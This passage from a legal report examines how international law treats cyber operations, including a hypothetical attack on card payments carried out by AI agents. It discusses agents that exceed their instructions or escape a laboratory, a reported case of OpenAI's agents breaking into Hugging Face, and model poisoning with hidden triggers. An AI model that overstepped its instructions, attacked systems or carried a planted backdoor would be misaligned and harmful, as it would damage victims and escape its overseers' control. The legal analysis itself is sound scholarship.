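Governments may avoid taking specific legal positions on such cases because they might want to carry out similar operations themselves, according to one suggestion at the Estonian workshops. Participants generally agreed that force requires physical destruction, though some would also require harm to human life. They discussed whether a programmer's mistake could be a use of force, citing Stuxnet's spread beyond the Iranian plant, but did not agree on the role of intent. That question will matter more if governments use AI agents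 that sometimes choose their own targets.

### Volt Typhoon: is hidden access a threat?

Article 2(4) forbids threatening force as well as using it. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war. China denied involvement.

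Preparation of this kind does no immediate damage, so the access is hard to call a use of force. Whether it is a threat depends partly on whether a state can threaten somebody secretly. Japan describes a threat of force as a state indicating that it will use force unless another state accepts its demands. By that description, hackers who try to stay hidden are not threatening anyone.

The Estonian workshops considered a similar case, in which a state plants destructive code in another state's satellites. Some participants thought the code would be a threat of force if someone found it before it took effect. Others objected that a victim can't feel threatened by something it doesn't know about, and one participant thought secret North Korean tunnels raised the same problem. Some compared code that would go off automatically to a landmine and thought that planting it might already be a use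 of force.

Volt Typhoon is a weaker case than the satellite code. The group relied mainly on stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools, so there was little malware to compare to a landmine. That kind of access can be used for spying as well as sabotage, and even sabotage might not count as force if it stopped a service without causing physical harm. The objection about secrecy no longer applies once the access has been discovered, but there is still no demand.

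The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a warning. If they were right, the access and the warning together look much more like a threat of force than the access did alone.

Even an unlawful threat wouldn't by itself allow the United States to strike first. Australia accepts force before an armed attack only when the attacker is clearly committed to it and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. France requires the attack to be imminent and certain. Hackers who have left their access unused for five years do not obviously meet either test. But Australia's attorney-general warned in 2017 that a cyberattack might begin in a split second, which could leave the victim no recognisable last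 chance. AI agents that can break in within days would worsen this problem, because an attacker would have less need to prepare years ahead and risk discovery.

### What IHL means by an attack

Even during an armed conflict, IHL covers only operations connected with that conflict. A ransomware gang that extorts a clinic in a country at war still falls under ordinary criminal law if the extortion is unrelated to the fighting.

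For operations that IHL does cover, much of the protection for civilians depends on whether they are "attacks". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Anyone who launches one must obey three principles:

- Distinction: attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
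- Precaution: check the target and do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm.

Lawyers have argued for years about which cyber operations are violent in this sense. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja arranges the possible answers from narrowest to widest. The narrowest is that no cyber operation is an attack, which nobody defends publicly. The next is that an attack must be likely to injure people or damage physical objects. A slightly wider version also counts breakdowns that require replacing physical parts. Others count any operation that disables a system, and the widest view adds the corruption or destruction of data. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* requires injury or physical damage, though most of the experts who wrote it counted the need to replace parts as damage. Ukraine recently took much the same position.

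A UN Institute for Disarmament Research study, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), found 24 states that had mentioned the notion of attack in their published positions. Six, including Israel, Denmark and the UK, lean towards a narrow reading that requires physical harm or something equivalent. Twelve accept a broad reading that can include loss of function, and the other six have not taken a side. France's reading is among the broadest, since it counts an operation as an attack if a system stops providing its service, even temporarily.

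Only 11 states have addressed whether data is an "object" that IHL can protect. Seven say it is, Israel and Denmark say it isn't, and two want to study the question further. Most governments have taken no position on either dispute, so splits of twelve to six and seven to two are poor evidence of what states in general accept.

The narrow reading is closer to the text because "violence" usually suggests physical harm and lawyers have traditionally understood objects as visible and tangible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its case for broader protection on the purpose of international humanitarian law. A society can recover more easily from losing a tax office than from losing everyone's tax records, and the ICRC thinks protecting only the building would defeat that purpose.

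A broad reading could also mean that many past cyber incidents started armed conflicts, an unwelcome result that came up in the Estonian workshops. An armed conflict between states begins when one resorts to armed force against another, so this would follow if disabling a computer system counted as an IHL attack and every IHL attack counted as armed force. Governments could avoid this by using a stricter test for the start of a conflict than for an attack within one. The workshop report describes the meaning of "resort to armed force" in cyberspace as unsettled.

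### Two wipers, two readings

Biggio and Kastelic test the readings on a hypothetical wartime operation. A state's armed forces plan to release a wiper, malware that destroys data, into the control system of a power grid that supplies two data centres. One centre runs military simulations, and the other stores civilian social security records. In the first version, the wiper is likely to cause fires at both centres. In the second, it deletes data but causes no physical damage. The table pairs the narrow reading of "attack" with the view that data is not an object, and the broad reading with the view that it is.

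| | Fires, narrow reading | Fires, broad reading | Deleted data only, narrow reading | Deleted data only, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an attack? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distinction | Buildings and hardware can be military objectives; data can't | Military data can be an objective; civilian data is protected | The rules on attacks do not apply | The wiper must be aimed at military data and must not spread uncontrollably |
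| Proportionality | Count harm to people, buildings and equipment | Count lost civilian data too | No assessment required | Weigh lost civilian data against the military advantage |
| Precaution | Reduce physical harm | Reduce data loss too | Only a general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians | Reduce data loss and choose the least harmful of similar targets |

Suppose the civilian centre holds the only records of two million people's pensions, and its servers would cost €10 million to replace. If the wiper causes a fire, under the narrow reading a commander has to consider the building, the servers and anyone inside, but not the records. Under the broad reading, the records also count, and they could easily make the attack disproportionate.

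The readings differ far more when an operation causes no physical damage. On the narrow reading, the commander can delete the pension records as a side effect without weighing that loss against the military gain. On the broad reading, a wiper that spreads through civilian and military files alike is an indiscriminate attack and therefore unlawful. The broad reading may also require the commander to delete the military's data rather than burn down its data centre if both would achieve about the same result, because deletion puts fewer civilians at risk.

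Biggio and Kastelic are not quite consistent about whether the narrow reading lets a commander aim directly at the pension records. They first say that even operations short of an attack may target only military objectives, but when discussing the scenario, they say that the rules on distinction do not apply. Their first statement fits the Protocol better, since Article 48 requires parties to direct their "operations", not just their attacks, against military objectives. If that statement is right, the main gap in the narrow reading concerns civilian data that a state destroys while aiming at something else.

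The narrow reading also has exceptions. Israel and Denmark accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it is likely to harm people or physical objects. Deleting a hospital's drug records could qualify. IHL also gives medical services special protection, however "attack" is defined. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, an electronic equivalent of the red cross for medical systems, but it would mark only systems that IHL already protects. Liivoja considers broader treaty reform unrealistic for now, so governments will have to settle the remaining questions through military manuals, national laws and published positions.

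### The harms that remain outside

IHL offers no protection in peacetime, and the Charter clearly permits self-defence only against something close to large-scale physical destruction. The Charter therefore gives no right to respond with force to stolen secrets, forged leaks, planted news stories or a theft from an exchange like Binance. It also gives no clear right to do so when hackers close a factory, cut off electricity for a few days without hurting anyone, or hold unused access to a water company's network. If a state deliberately wrecked another's banking system, Norway might call it force, but the United States probably would not. An accident like the one at Hugging Face is outside both bodies of law, because no state was using force and there was no war.

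Even in war, the law covers only some of these harms. Under the narrow reading, a military operation that takes civilian banks offline or erases civilian records as a side effect does not have to pass a proportionality test unless physical harm is likely or a special protection applies. Participants in the Estonian workshops generally agreed that copying data is not an attack if nothing further happens, and this would also hold under most broad readings. Propaganda aimed at civilians is usually not an attack either.

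Neither reading covers lost income. The proportionality rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. If an operation closes a country's ports for a month, the unpaid wages do not count by themselves, although the disabled port systems might on the broad reading. The workshops also did not settle how far IHL extends beyond the territory of the countries at war. The answer would matter to a foreign shipping company hit by malware like NotPetya.

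Conduct can fall outside the laws of war and still be unlawful. A state that cuts off its neighbour's electricity may have violated the neighbour's sovereignty or illegally coerced it, and either wrong allows the neighbour to respond in ways that do not involve force.

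## What may a state do in response when the harm falls short of force?

Kello thinks the peaceful responses open to a wronged state are too weak to stop unpeace. He uses the term "cyber legalism" for the Western habit of relying on existing international law to restrain cyber conflict. In his account, Western governments hold themselves to a strict reading of the law and expect their rivals to do the same. Russia and China say they accept international law but read it as placing few limits on conduct below the threshold of war. The law therefore restricts the victim's response "more tightly than the attacker's initial move".

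He argues that victims often can't show that an attack broke any rule. Even when they can, the main legal remedy is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer comply. He thinks countermeasures are nearly useless because the victim must give notice, may act only against states, may not act together with allies, and may not try to deter future attacks.

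Kello believes Western restraint is sincere. One of his examples is the Bush administration's decision not to attack Iraq's financial system before the 2003 invasion. Law may not have been the main reason, though. The New York Times reported in 2009 that officials feared the damage would spread to banks in other countries.

### An invented attack on card payments

Suppose AI agents on rented servers in one country break into the company that processes nearly all of a neighbouring country's card payments. They change its settings so that it refuses every transaction. For four days shops can take only cash, and businesses lose €300 million before engineers restore the service. The agents damage no equipment and hurt nobody. No group claims the attack or makes a demand, and investigators can't tell who started the agents.

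Below, "the victim" is the country whose payments stopped, and "the host" is the country where the servers are. Few governments would call the attack a use of force, so the victim has to look for a lesser breach of international law.

### Did the attack break a rule?

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). Courts and governments treat much of the text as binding custom, although it is not a treaty. To establish an internationally wrongful act under Article 2, the victim must show that the conduct is legally attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations.

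#### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. Most governments that have published a view treat it as a rule that another state can break by interfering with computers in that territory. Denmark, for example, calls it a "primary rule" whose breach is an internationally wrongful act. Governments disagree about how much interference breaks the rule.

Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides states into three groups by when they think a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty. France and the African Union lead the strictest group. The African Union (2024), in a common position for its 55 members, holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state is unlawful, however little harm it does. Most Western states form the second group, which requires physical damage, a loss of function or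 interference with an inherently governmental activity, such as collecting taxes. The third group, the UK and the US, wants to keep its freedom to operate in foreign networks. The UK regards sovereignty as a principle behind other rules and doesn't accept that it is a separate rule that a state can breach in cyberspace. The US has avoided committing itself.

If a state was behind the payments attack, it broke the African Union's rule as soon as the agents entered the payment system. It probably also broke the rule as most Western states understand it, because the system stopped working, but the *Tallinn Manual* experts never agreed on how serious a loss of function has to be to count as a breach. On the British view, the victim would need to rely on a different rule.

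The African Union fears that a threshold of harm would mainly benefit powerful states, which have the skill to intrude on others without crossing it. For similar reasons, it rejects any right to respond to a cyberattack by enforcing the law on another state's territory, even if this causes no harm. Having no threshold makes it easier for the victim to show a breach, but the ban on enforcement abroad makes it harder to lawfully switch off the attacking servers in another country.

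#### Non-intervention

The rule of non-intervention forbids one state to coerce another in matters the second is free to decide for itself, such as economic policy. If the attackers had offered to restore card payments once the victim withdrew from a peacekeeping mission, the coercion would be obvious. Without a demand, the victim would have to argue that the attack was coercive because it took away its control of its own financial system.

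Britain might accept that argument. Jeremy Wright, then the attorney general, said in 2018 that a hostile state's cyber intervention in the stability of the financial system would surely break the non-intervention rule. For a serious outage, Britain may therefore use that rule to reach the same result that other states reach through sovereignty.

The African Union defines coercion as a policy "designed to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State". The policy need not remove all of the victim's choices, and a failed attempt still counts. The word "designed" could matter for AI agents. If a state's hackers wanted only to steal card numbers and their AI agents broke the payment system by mistake, the state had no policy of restraining anyone. The outage could then violate sovereignty without being an unlawful intervention.

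#### Due diligence

A state may also be responsible for its own failure to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The African Union reads this as a duty to take feasible steps, within a state's means, once the state knows or should know of an attack. The steps need not succeed. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* lists twelve states that accept a general duty of this kind for cyber operations, including Australia, Germany and Japan. Britain and the US do not think this duty has become binding in cyberspace.

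Suppose the victim sends the host the servers' addresses on the first morning. The host then can't easily claim ignorance. If its police could shut the servers down but do nothing for three days, the host has probably broken the duty. It hasn't broken the duty if the police act that afternoon but the agents have already copied themselves to a third country.

The African Union describes the duty as preventing or halting "an internationally wrongful act", which strictly speaking only a state can commit. But it also says the duty is useful because non-state actors carry out many of the attacks, so it presumably means acts that would be wrongful if a state had committed them.

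### How far NATO's members agree

*International Legal Perspectives on Cyber Operations*, Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu's CCDCOE survey of allied positions on force, also covers these peacetime rules. According to ComplexDiscovery's account of the paper, 17 of the 32 allies have issued national positions, and another ten are covered only by a declaration that the EU adopted in November 2024. The other five, Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, have published no position.

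*A legal map of cyberspace* notes that the EU declaration does not prejudice its members' current or future national positions, so the ten may say something different later.

Kasper and Veersalu conclude that most allies would probably treat substantial harm on a state's territory as a breach of sovereignty, but not negligible effects. For anything in between, the allies look at the scope, scale, impact and severity of the operation. A four-day national outage is in between, but towards the serious end. The allies also agree that tampering with another state's election by cyber means can breach the rule of non-intervention, and most accept due diligence as a binding duty.

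No ally has called for a new treaty, and several say that existing law is enough. This is some evidence against Kello's view that the law is inadequate, but governments that run their own operations in foreign networks have a reason not to ask for tighter rules. Kasper and Veersalu also warn that the allies' positions differ in detail and that silence on a point doesn't signal agreement.

### Should breaking into an AI system be enough?

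Kurosaki argues that a threshold based on harm protects AI systems poorly. Suppose the payments company uses an AI model to detect fraud. Instead of stopping payments, a foreign state's agents copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company's systems keep working normally, so most Western states would see no breach of sovereignty. The British approach wouldn't help either, because the theft doesn't force the victim to change any policy. Under the strict rule, however, the break-in itself would breach sovereignty.

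The threshold is even harder to apply to model poisoning. The agents could slip false records into the training data so that the model later ignores fraud from certain accounts. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. A poisoned model may behave normally until a trigger appears, perhaps years later. One could argue that the model had lost some function from the start, but the victim couldn't demonstrate the loss until the trigger appeared.

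Kurosaki expects these dangers to push the law towards the strict rule, because states with valuable AI systems now have more to protect. The Biden administration, for example, put export controls on the weights of advanced models on national security grounds, though the Trump administration rescinded them in May 2025.

The argument about protection is persuasive, but the prediction is less so, because a government can want its models protected without accepting a rule that would make its own spying unlawful. When hackers stole the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the US government in 2015, a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called it "honorable espionage work". The strict rule would make each such theft a wrongful act, and each discovered American theft would expose the United States to countermeasures. Kurosaki claims only that Washington's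 legal position conflicts with its policy on AI, not that Washington must adopt the rule. The survey found little sign that most NATO members are ready to drop the threshold.

### When are an AI agent's acts the acts of a state?

Technical attribution might establish which computers ran the agents and who paid for them, while legal attribution determines whether a state is responsible for what the agents did. The 2001 articles do not mention AI, but they cover the people and organisations that use it.

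Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as conduct of the state. If a military unit starts AI agents, they are the unit's tools, as malware would be, so running them is the unit's conduct and therefore the state's. The agents don't need to be organs themselves, and no country's law gives them that status.

Under Article 7, an organ's conduct is still attributed to the state when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The article is about people and institutions, so it would clearly cover an officer who released AI agents without permission. It would be strange if it didn't also cover an officer whose agents went beyond their instructions. If a military unit told its agents only to look around the payment company's network and they stopped payments, the state therefore couldn't avoid attribution by showing that nobody had told them to. The state might still argue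 that it hadn't broken a rule against coercion, since coercion seems to require a purpose.

A state that releases agents known to choose their own targets would also struggle to plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it unable to meet an obligation. Article 23 excludes the plea if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, and releasing such agents looks like accepting that risk.

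Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If an intelligence service hires a gang to stop the payments, the state is responsible for the attack even though the gang's agents carry it out. If the service hires the gang only to spy and the agents stop the payments, the state's responsibility is much less clear. Article 7 covers organs and bodies with governmental authority that exceed their instructions, but not hired outsiders who do so, so responsibility would depend largely on how closely the service controlled the operation. A government could reduce its legal exposure by paying outsiders to run its least predictable agents.

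Article 11 applies when a state later acknowledges and adopts conduct as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice held that the seizure had become an act of the state. If the host found the agents already running and announced that it would keep payments offline until the victim changed a policy, it would be responsible from then on. Newspaper articles praising the attack would not be enough to make the host responsible.

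### The lawful responses

#### Retorsion

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. The International Law Commission's commentary on the articles (2001) gives examples such as restricting diplomatic relations, imposing embargoes and withdrawing voluntary aid. The victim state doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law or that the conduct is legally attributable to a state, so it can use retorsion even when the evidence is uncertain.

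Treaties limit what counts as retorsion, so a trade ban that breaks a treaty needs some other justification. When Western governments banned Argentine imports during the Falklands conflict in 1982, the ban went against world trade rules, and governments disputed whether a national security exception covered it.

Even so, the option of retorsion weakens Kello's case. The measures he recommends include economic sanctions on whole industries, penalties in arms control negotiations and stronger security guarantees for Taiwan. Governments can do most of this without breaking any legal obligation. Where Western governments chose mild sanctions against a few officials, they probably held back for reasons other than international law.

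#### Countermeasures

A countermeasure allows the victim to do something that would normally be unlawful. If investigators eventually showed that a foreign state had ordered the payments attack, the procedure would be roughly this:

1. The victim calls on the responsible state to stop, if the attack is still going on, and to make reparation. Under Article 36, compensation can include lost profits.
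2. It gives notice that it has decided to take countermeasures and offers to negotiate (Article 52).
3. It suspends an obligation that it owes to that state. For example, it could freeze €300 million of the state's funds or stop observing an agreement on landing rights for its airlines.
4. It lifts the measure once the state has complied (Article 53). It must also suspend it if the wrongful act has ended and a court with power to bind both sides is hearing the dispute.

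Article 50 bars the victim state from using force, violating fundamental human rights or arresting the other state's diplomats. Article 49 also requires measures to be reversible as far as possible, so the victim may freeze the other state's money but should not spend it.

The measure must be proportionate under Article 51, but it need not match the wrong exactly or do equal harm. When France refused to let an American airline change to a different-sized aircraft in London on its way to Paris, the United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitration tribunal in 1978 did not find this clearly disproportionate. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when it held that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by diverting the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. A lawful response to a payments outage could therefore do somewhat more harm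 than the outage did, but not vastly more, and it doesn't have to be a cyber operation.

The commission warns that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk. If the victim freezes the wrong state's money, it commits a wrongful act itself. CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* reports that international courts tend to require "clear and convincing evidence". Canada asks only for reasonable grounds and says that the victim need not publish the kind of evidence a court would want. Canada's standard makes it easier to start a response, but its opinion would not protect the victim if a court later disagreed.

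Brazil questions whether the articles on countermeasures reflect binding custom. It also worries that attackers can disguise an operation so that the victim retaliates against an innocent state. The African Union has reserved its position on whether countermeasures are lawful.

#### Necessity

Necessity doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong, so a state may be able to invoke it without knowing who caused the harm. Article 25 excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and the victim state can't use the plea if it contributed to the situation. The victim state may have to pay for any damage its act causes.

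During the outage, the victim might want to hack into the rented servers in the host's territory and switch them off. A working payment system is probably an essential interest. The victim would find it harder to show that the peril is grave, because people still have cash, and harder still to show that there is no other way to stop the attack. If the host's police would shut the servers down on request, or engineers could disconnect the payment company from the internet, necessity doesn't apply. Once the cards work again, the peril is over unless another attack is imminent.

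The victim may not need the plea, because on the view that sovereignty protects only against real harm, turning off one rented server may do too little damage to be unlawful. Kurosaki notes that Japan relies on this latitude for the "remote access and neutralization measures" in its cyber defence plans. The vagueness of the rules, which Kello treats as an obstacle for victims, gives them more freedom to act here. The state hosting the server could still object, particularly if it belongs to the African Union.

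### Kello's four limits

#### Prior notice

Kello is right that Article 52 requires notice, but he omits an important exception for urgent countermeasures. The victim may take these without first announcing them or offering to negotiate if they are necessary to preserve its rights. The commission's example is a state that would empty its foreign bank accounts if it knew that a freeze was coming. The article's text still requires the victim to demand that the offending state comply with its obligations, but the commission accepts that the countermeasure may follow very soon after that demand.

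Several governments have since applied the exception to cyber operations. Austria and the Czech Republic accept that urgency can remove the need for notice. Costa Rica goes further and would drop all the procedural steps when they would defeat the countermeasure's purpose. Denmark says notice may not always be feasible, while Canada thinks state practice has yet to define the requirement. The victim in the payments case probably wouldn't have to warn hostile hackers before disabling their servers.

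#### Only against states

Article 49 supports Kello here, since it allows countermeasures only against a state responsible for a wrongful act. But this limit protects proxies, his main worry, less than he suggests. If a state directs a gang's attack, the victim can take countermeasures against that state. Denmark adds that in some circumstances these may include action against a non-state group. If the state merely shelters the gang, a victim that considers due diligence a binding duty can respond to the state's breach of it.

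The limit matters when the harm comes from an accident or from a gang that no state directs or knowingly protects. It also matters when the servers are in a third country, because a countermeasure doesn't excuse the breach of an obligation to that country. This helps to explain why, after the Sony attack, plans to hit North Korea through other countries' networks alarmed American lawyers.

#### No collective action

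Allies can respond together by retorsion, but states dispute whether an ally that has not itself been attacked may take countermeasures. In 2001 the commission found little practice and no clearly recognised right, and Article 54 leaves the question open. Twenty years later, Kello stated the prohibition too firmly, because Estonia had already argued in 2019 that uninjured states may take countermeasures to help an injured one.

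*States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Delerue, 2025) found that eleven states had expressed a public view on countermeasures by uninjured states by February 2025. Six clearly supported some form of them: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. France has rejected the idea, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it.

Even the six do not all support the same kind of countermeasure. Delerue distinguishes countermeasures that an ally takes at the victim's request from those that any state may take because the wrong, such as genocide, offends the whole international community. Austria supports the second kind but says cyber activities would rarely qualify, so its position would probably not help in the payments case. Costa Rica would also allow countermeasures at the victim's request. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025)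 propose a four-factor test for collective countermeasures, but it is not yet law.

According to Chatham House's summary of a 2024 paper, states that weren't injured can't take countermeasures themselves, but they may help the victim take them as long as the help breaks no other rule. Such help is useful to a country with few cyber specialists. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) describes how Costa Rica responded to a ransomware attack in 2022 by declaring a national emergency and seeking technical help from Microsoft, the US, Israel and Spain. In the payments case, an ally could trace the agents and lend specialists to the victim, while the victim decided on the countermeasure.

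#### No deterrence

Kello's strongest point is that countermeasures are not meant to punish or to frighten others. The commission calls them "a form of inducement, not punishment", and the states that discuss their purpose mostly agree. Austria rejects planting destructive code in another state's networks before that state has done anything wrong.

However, he describes the limit a little too narrowly when he says that the wrongful act must be ongoing. Denmark says much the same, but the commission allows countermeasures to secure reparation after the act has ended. Otherwise a state could avoid countermeasures by attacking quickly and then stopping. In the payments case, the victim could keep the €300 million frozen until the other state paid for the outage, and the prospect of paying might discourage a similar attack.

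The articles may also allow countermeasures aimed at preventing a repeat. Article 49 permits countermeasures to make a state comply with its obligations under Part Two, which include offering guarantees of non-repetition where circumstances require (Article 30). A victim could argue that a second payments outage justified keeping the freeze until the responsible state gave such a guarantee. The commission's commentary mentions only stopping the wrong and making reparation, so this argument is open to challenge.

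Neither route permits a penalty on top of compensation. Under Article 15, a victim can combine minor acts that were each lawful into a single breach only when the law defines the series as wrongful in aggregate, and there is no agreed rule of that kind for cyber campaigns. If Kello wants a punishment severe enough to deter, it must come from retorsion or a change in the law.

### If a state ordered it, tolerated it or had nothing to do with it

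| | A state ordered it | The host tolerated it | Nobody ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a wrongful act? | Probably; most states would see a breach of sovereignty, and Britain might see intervention | Yes, if due diligence is binding and the host knew and could have acted | Usually not, unless a state body was running the agents |
| Retorsion | Available | Available | Lawful, but often pointless |
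| Countermeasures | Against the state that ordered it | Against the host, for its own failure | None without a responsible state |
| Necessity | Possible during the outage | Possible during the outage | Possible during the outage |

A victim state has the most legal options when another state ordered the attack, but it may not be able to use them in time. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until five days after it announced the break-in, even though OpenAI had no wish to hide. A hostile intelligence service would try to hide its role, so investigators would probably still be working when the cards were working again. By then, the victim could use countermeasures only to seek reparation and perhaps guarantees of non-repetition. Kello's complaint about paralysis fits this situation well, although the delay would be caused mainly by a lack of evidence rather than gaps in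 the law.

If the host tolerated the attack, the victim has less to prove. It needs to show that the host knew about the servers and could have stopped them, and a dated warning with the correct addresses would be strong evidence of both. It doesn't have to show who wrote the agents' instructions. But failing to shut down servers is a lesser wrong than carrying out the attack, so a countermeasure that treated the host as the attacker might be disproportionate. If the host shares the British and American view of due diligence, it will deny that it broke any binding rule, and the victim's safest response is retorsion.

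If the agents escaped from a test at a military laboratory, the laboratory's conduct is attributable to the state under Article 4 because the laboratory is a state organ, even though no official ordered or wanted the attack. The victim could demand compensation and, if the state refused, take countermeasures.

If the agents escaped from a private AI company, no state has attacked anyone. On the view that due diligence is binding, the host state must act once it knows what is happening, and it meets that duty if it promptly orders the company to stop. The victim state's police could still investigate, though an accident may not be a crime if the offence requires intent. To recover the €300 million, the businesses would have to sue the AI company, possibly in the host state's courts.

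## Which institutions and AI rules already deal with this harm?

A victim state does not have to prove that another state broke international law before it raises the attack at the UN, freezes the hackers' money, consults its allies or asks foreign police for help. Newer laws also impose duties on the companies that develop AI models, whether or not a state is involved. These measures apply under different conditions, and the hypothetical attack on card payments would meet only some of them.

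### UN norms and the Global Mechanism

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them. Under one, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Under another, they should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public. Intentionally causing a four-day failure of card payments could therefore breach this second norm even if no equipment broke. But the norm covers only conduct that already violates a state's obligations under international law. A victim gains no new legal right from it, though it can describe the wrong in terms that every government has accepted.

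States discuss the norms at the UN in the Global Mechanism, which Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes as a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. It replaced a series of temporary groups. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* says it works in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. It decides by consensus, so a state accused of an attack can block any text that blames it.

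The first substantive plenary took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and AI came up often. States including France, Japan and Brazil said AI could help find software flaws faster and let less skilled attackers do more, according to UNIDIR's summary of the meeting, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The EU said attackers were using new AI models to exploit flaws almost as soon as anyone discovered them (*EU Statement*, 2026, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS).

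According to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Australia was concerned that AI could help attackers plan physical strikes and select targets. Russia complained that large technology companies, including AI developers, present themselves as neutral while working for their countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies. New Zealand wanted the forum to study only how AI affects cybersecurity and leave AI governance to other UN bodies.

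That session took place on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The norms are of little use in such a case because they are addressed to states.

Governments also disagreed about whether the norms are enough. The United States opposed any new binding agreement and warned against "searching for gaps that do not exist". Russia pressed for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian association's account of the meeting. Since either country can block the other, the norms will probably stay voluntary.

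Malawi and Albania raised the problem of repeated attacks. Malawi said that developing countries already struggle with one cyber incident and find a sustained campaign harder still. Albania reported more than 17 million attempted attacks on its systems in 2026, of which it classed nine as confirmed incidents. Any total for the attacks on Albania would depend on whether it counted attempts or confirmed incidents.

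The Mechanism's two thematic groups, which are supposed to do the detailed work, have not met yet. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their first meetings for 7–11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt will lead the group on emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the other, on the skills and institutions that countries need. So far the chair has proposed a topic, started assembling a pool of experts and sent out questions for discussion.

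EU Cyber Direct points out that the thematic groups will be able to discuss problems but not settle them. They may also have trouble getting expert advice. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied for accreditation to the Mechanism. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason, though some states do give one. Estonia, with the EU's support, objected to the Russian company Positive Technologies because they believe it helps Russian cyber operations. Delegations still disagree about whether the groups may hear from experts who can't attend the plenary.

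The Mechanism's most practical tool for an emergency is a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. If unidentified AI agents broke into a defence contractor, the contractor's government could use the directory to ask another government whether the agents came from there. Russia complained in July that the states accusing it of attacks had never used the directory. The complaint was self-interested, and a government that suspects Russia has little reason to believe its answer. But the directory could be valuable after an accident, when the other side wants to explain what happened.

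The UN discusses AI in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July. Its co-chairs produce summaries, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, but the Dialogue has no power to respond to an attack. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, chairs the Mechanism and co-chairs the Dialogue, which may help diplomats in each keep track of the other.

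### The EU's two sanctions regimes

The EU can sanction hackers without deciding that a state is legally responsible for what they did. *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) allows sanctions for cyberattacks from outside the Union that have a "significant effect", and for attempts that could have had one. Whether an effect is significant depends on factors such as how severely the attack disrupts economic activity, essential services or state functions, how many people and member states it affects, and how much economic loss it causes, for example through large-scale theft of funds or intellectual property.

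A purely financial loss can therefore be enough. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, summarises the regulation's definition of a cyber-attack as unauthorised access to, or interference with, information systems or data. That definition is close to the test that would have covered both the Binance and Hugging Face cases, but the regulation also sets a threshold of harm.

The member states must agree unanimously to put somebody on the list. They then freeze that person's assets in the EU, forbid EU citizens and companies to provide the person with funds, and ban the person from travelling to the Union. Under the decision that accompanies the regulation, listing somebody does not attribute the attack to a foreign state. In the payments case, the EU could therefore sanction the people who ran the agents if it knew their names, even if nobody could prove who employed them.

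On 13 July 2026, the EU used the regime on its largest scale yet. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) describes how the EU publicly held the 16th Centre, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service, responsible for espionage and sabotage of critical infrastructure. The EU also announced sanctions on nine individuals and four entities, and Britain imposed cyber sanctions in parallel for the first time.

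The targets included Media Land, a Russian "bulletproof" hosting company, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Such companies rent out servers and ignore complaints about what customers do with them. Targeting a hosting company is a useful precedent for AI agents, which also need computers to run on, because the supplier is sometimes easier to identify than the person instructing the agents.

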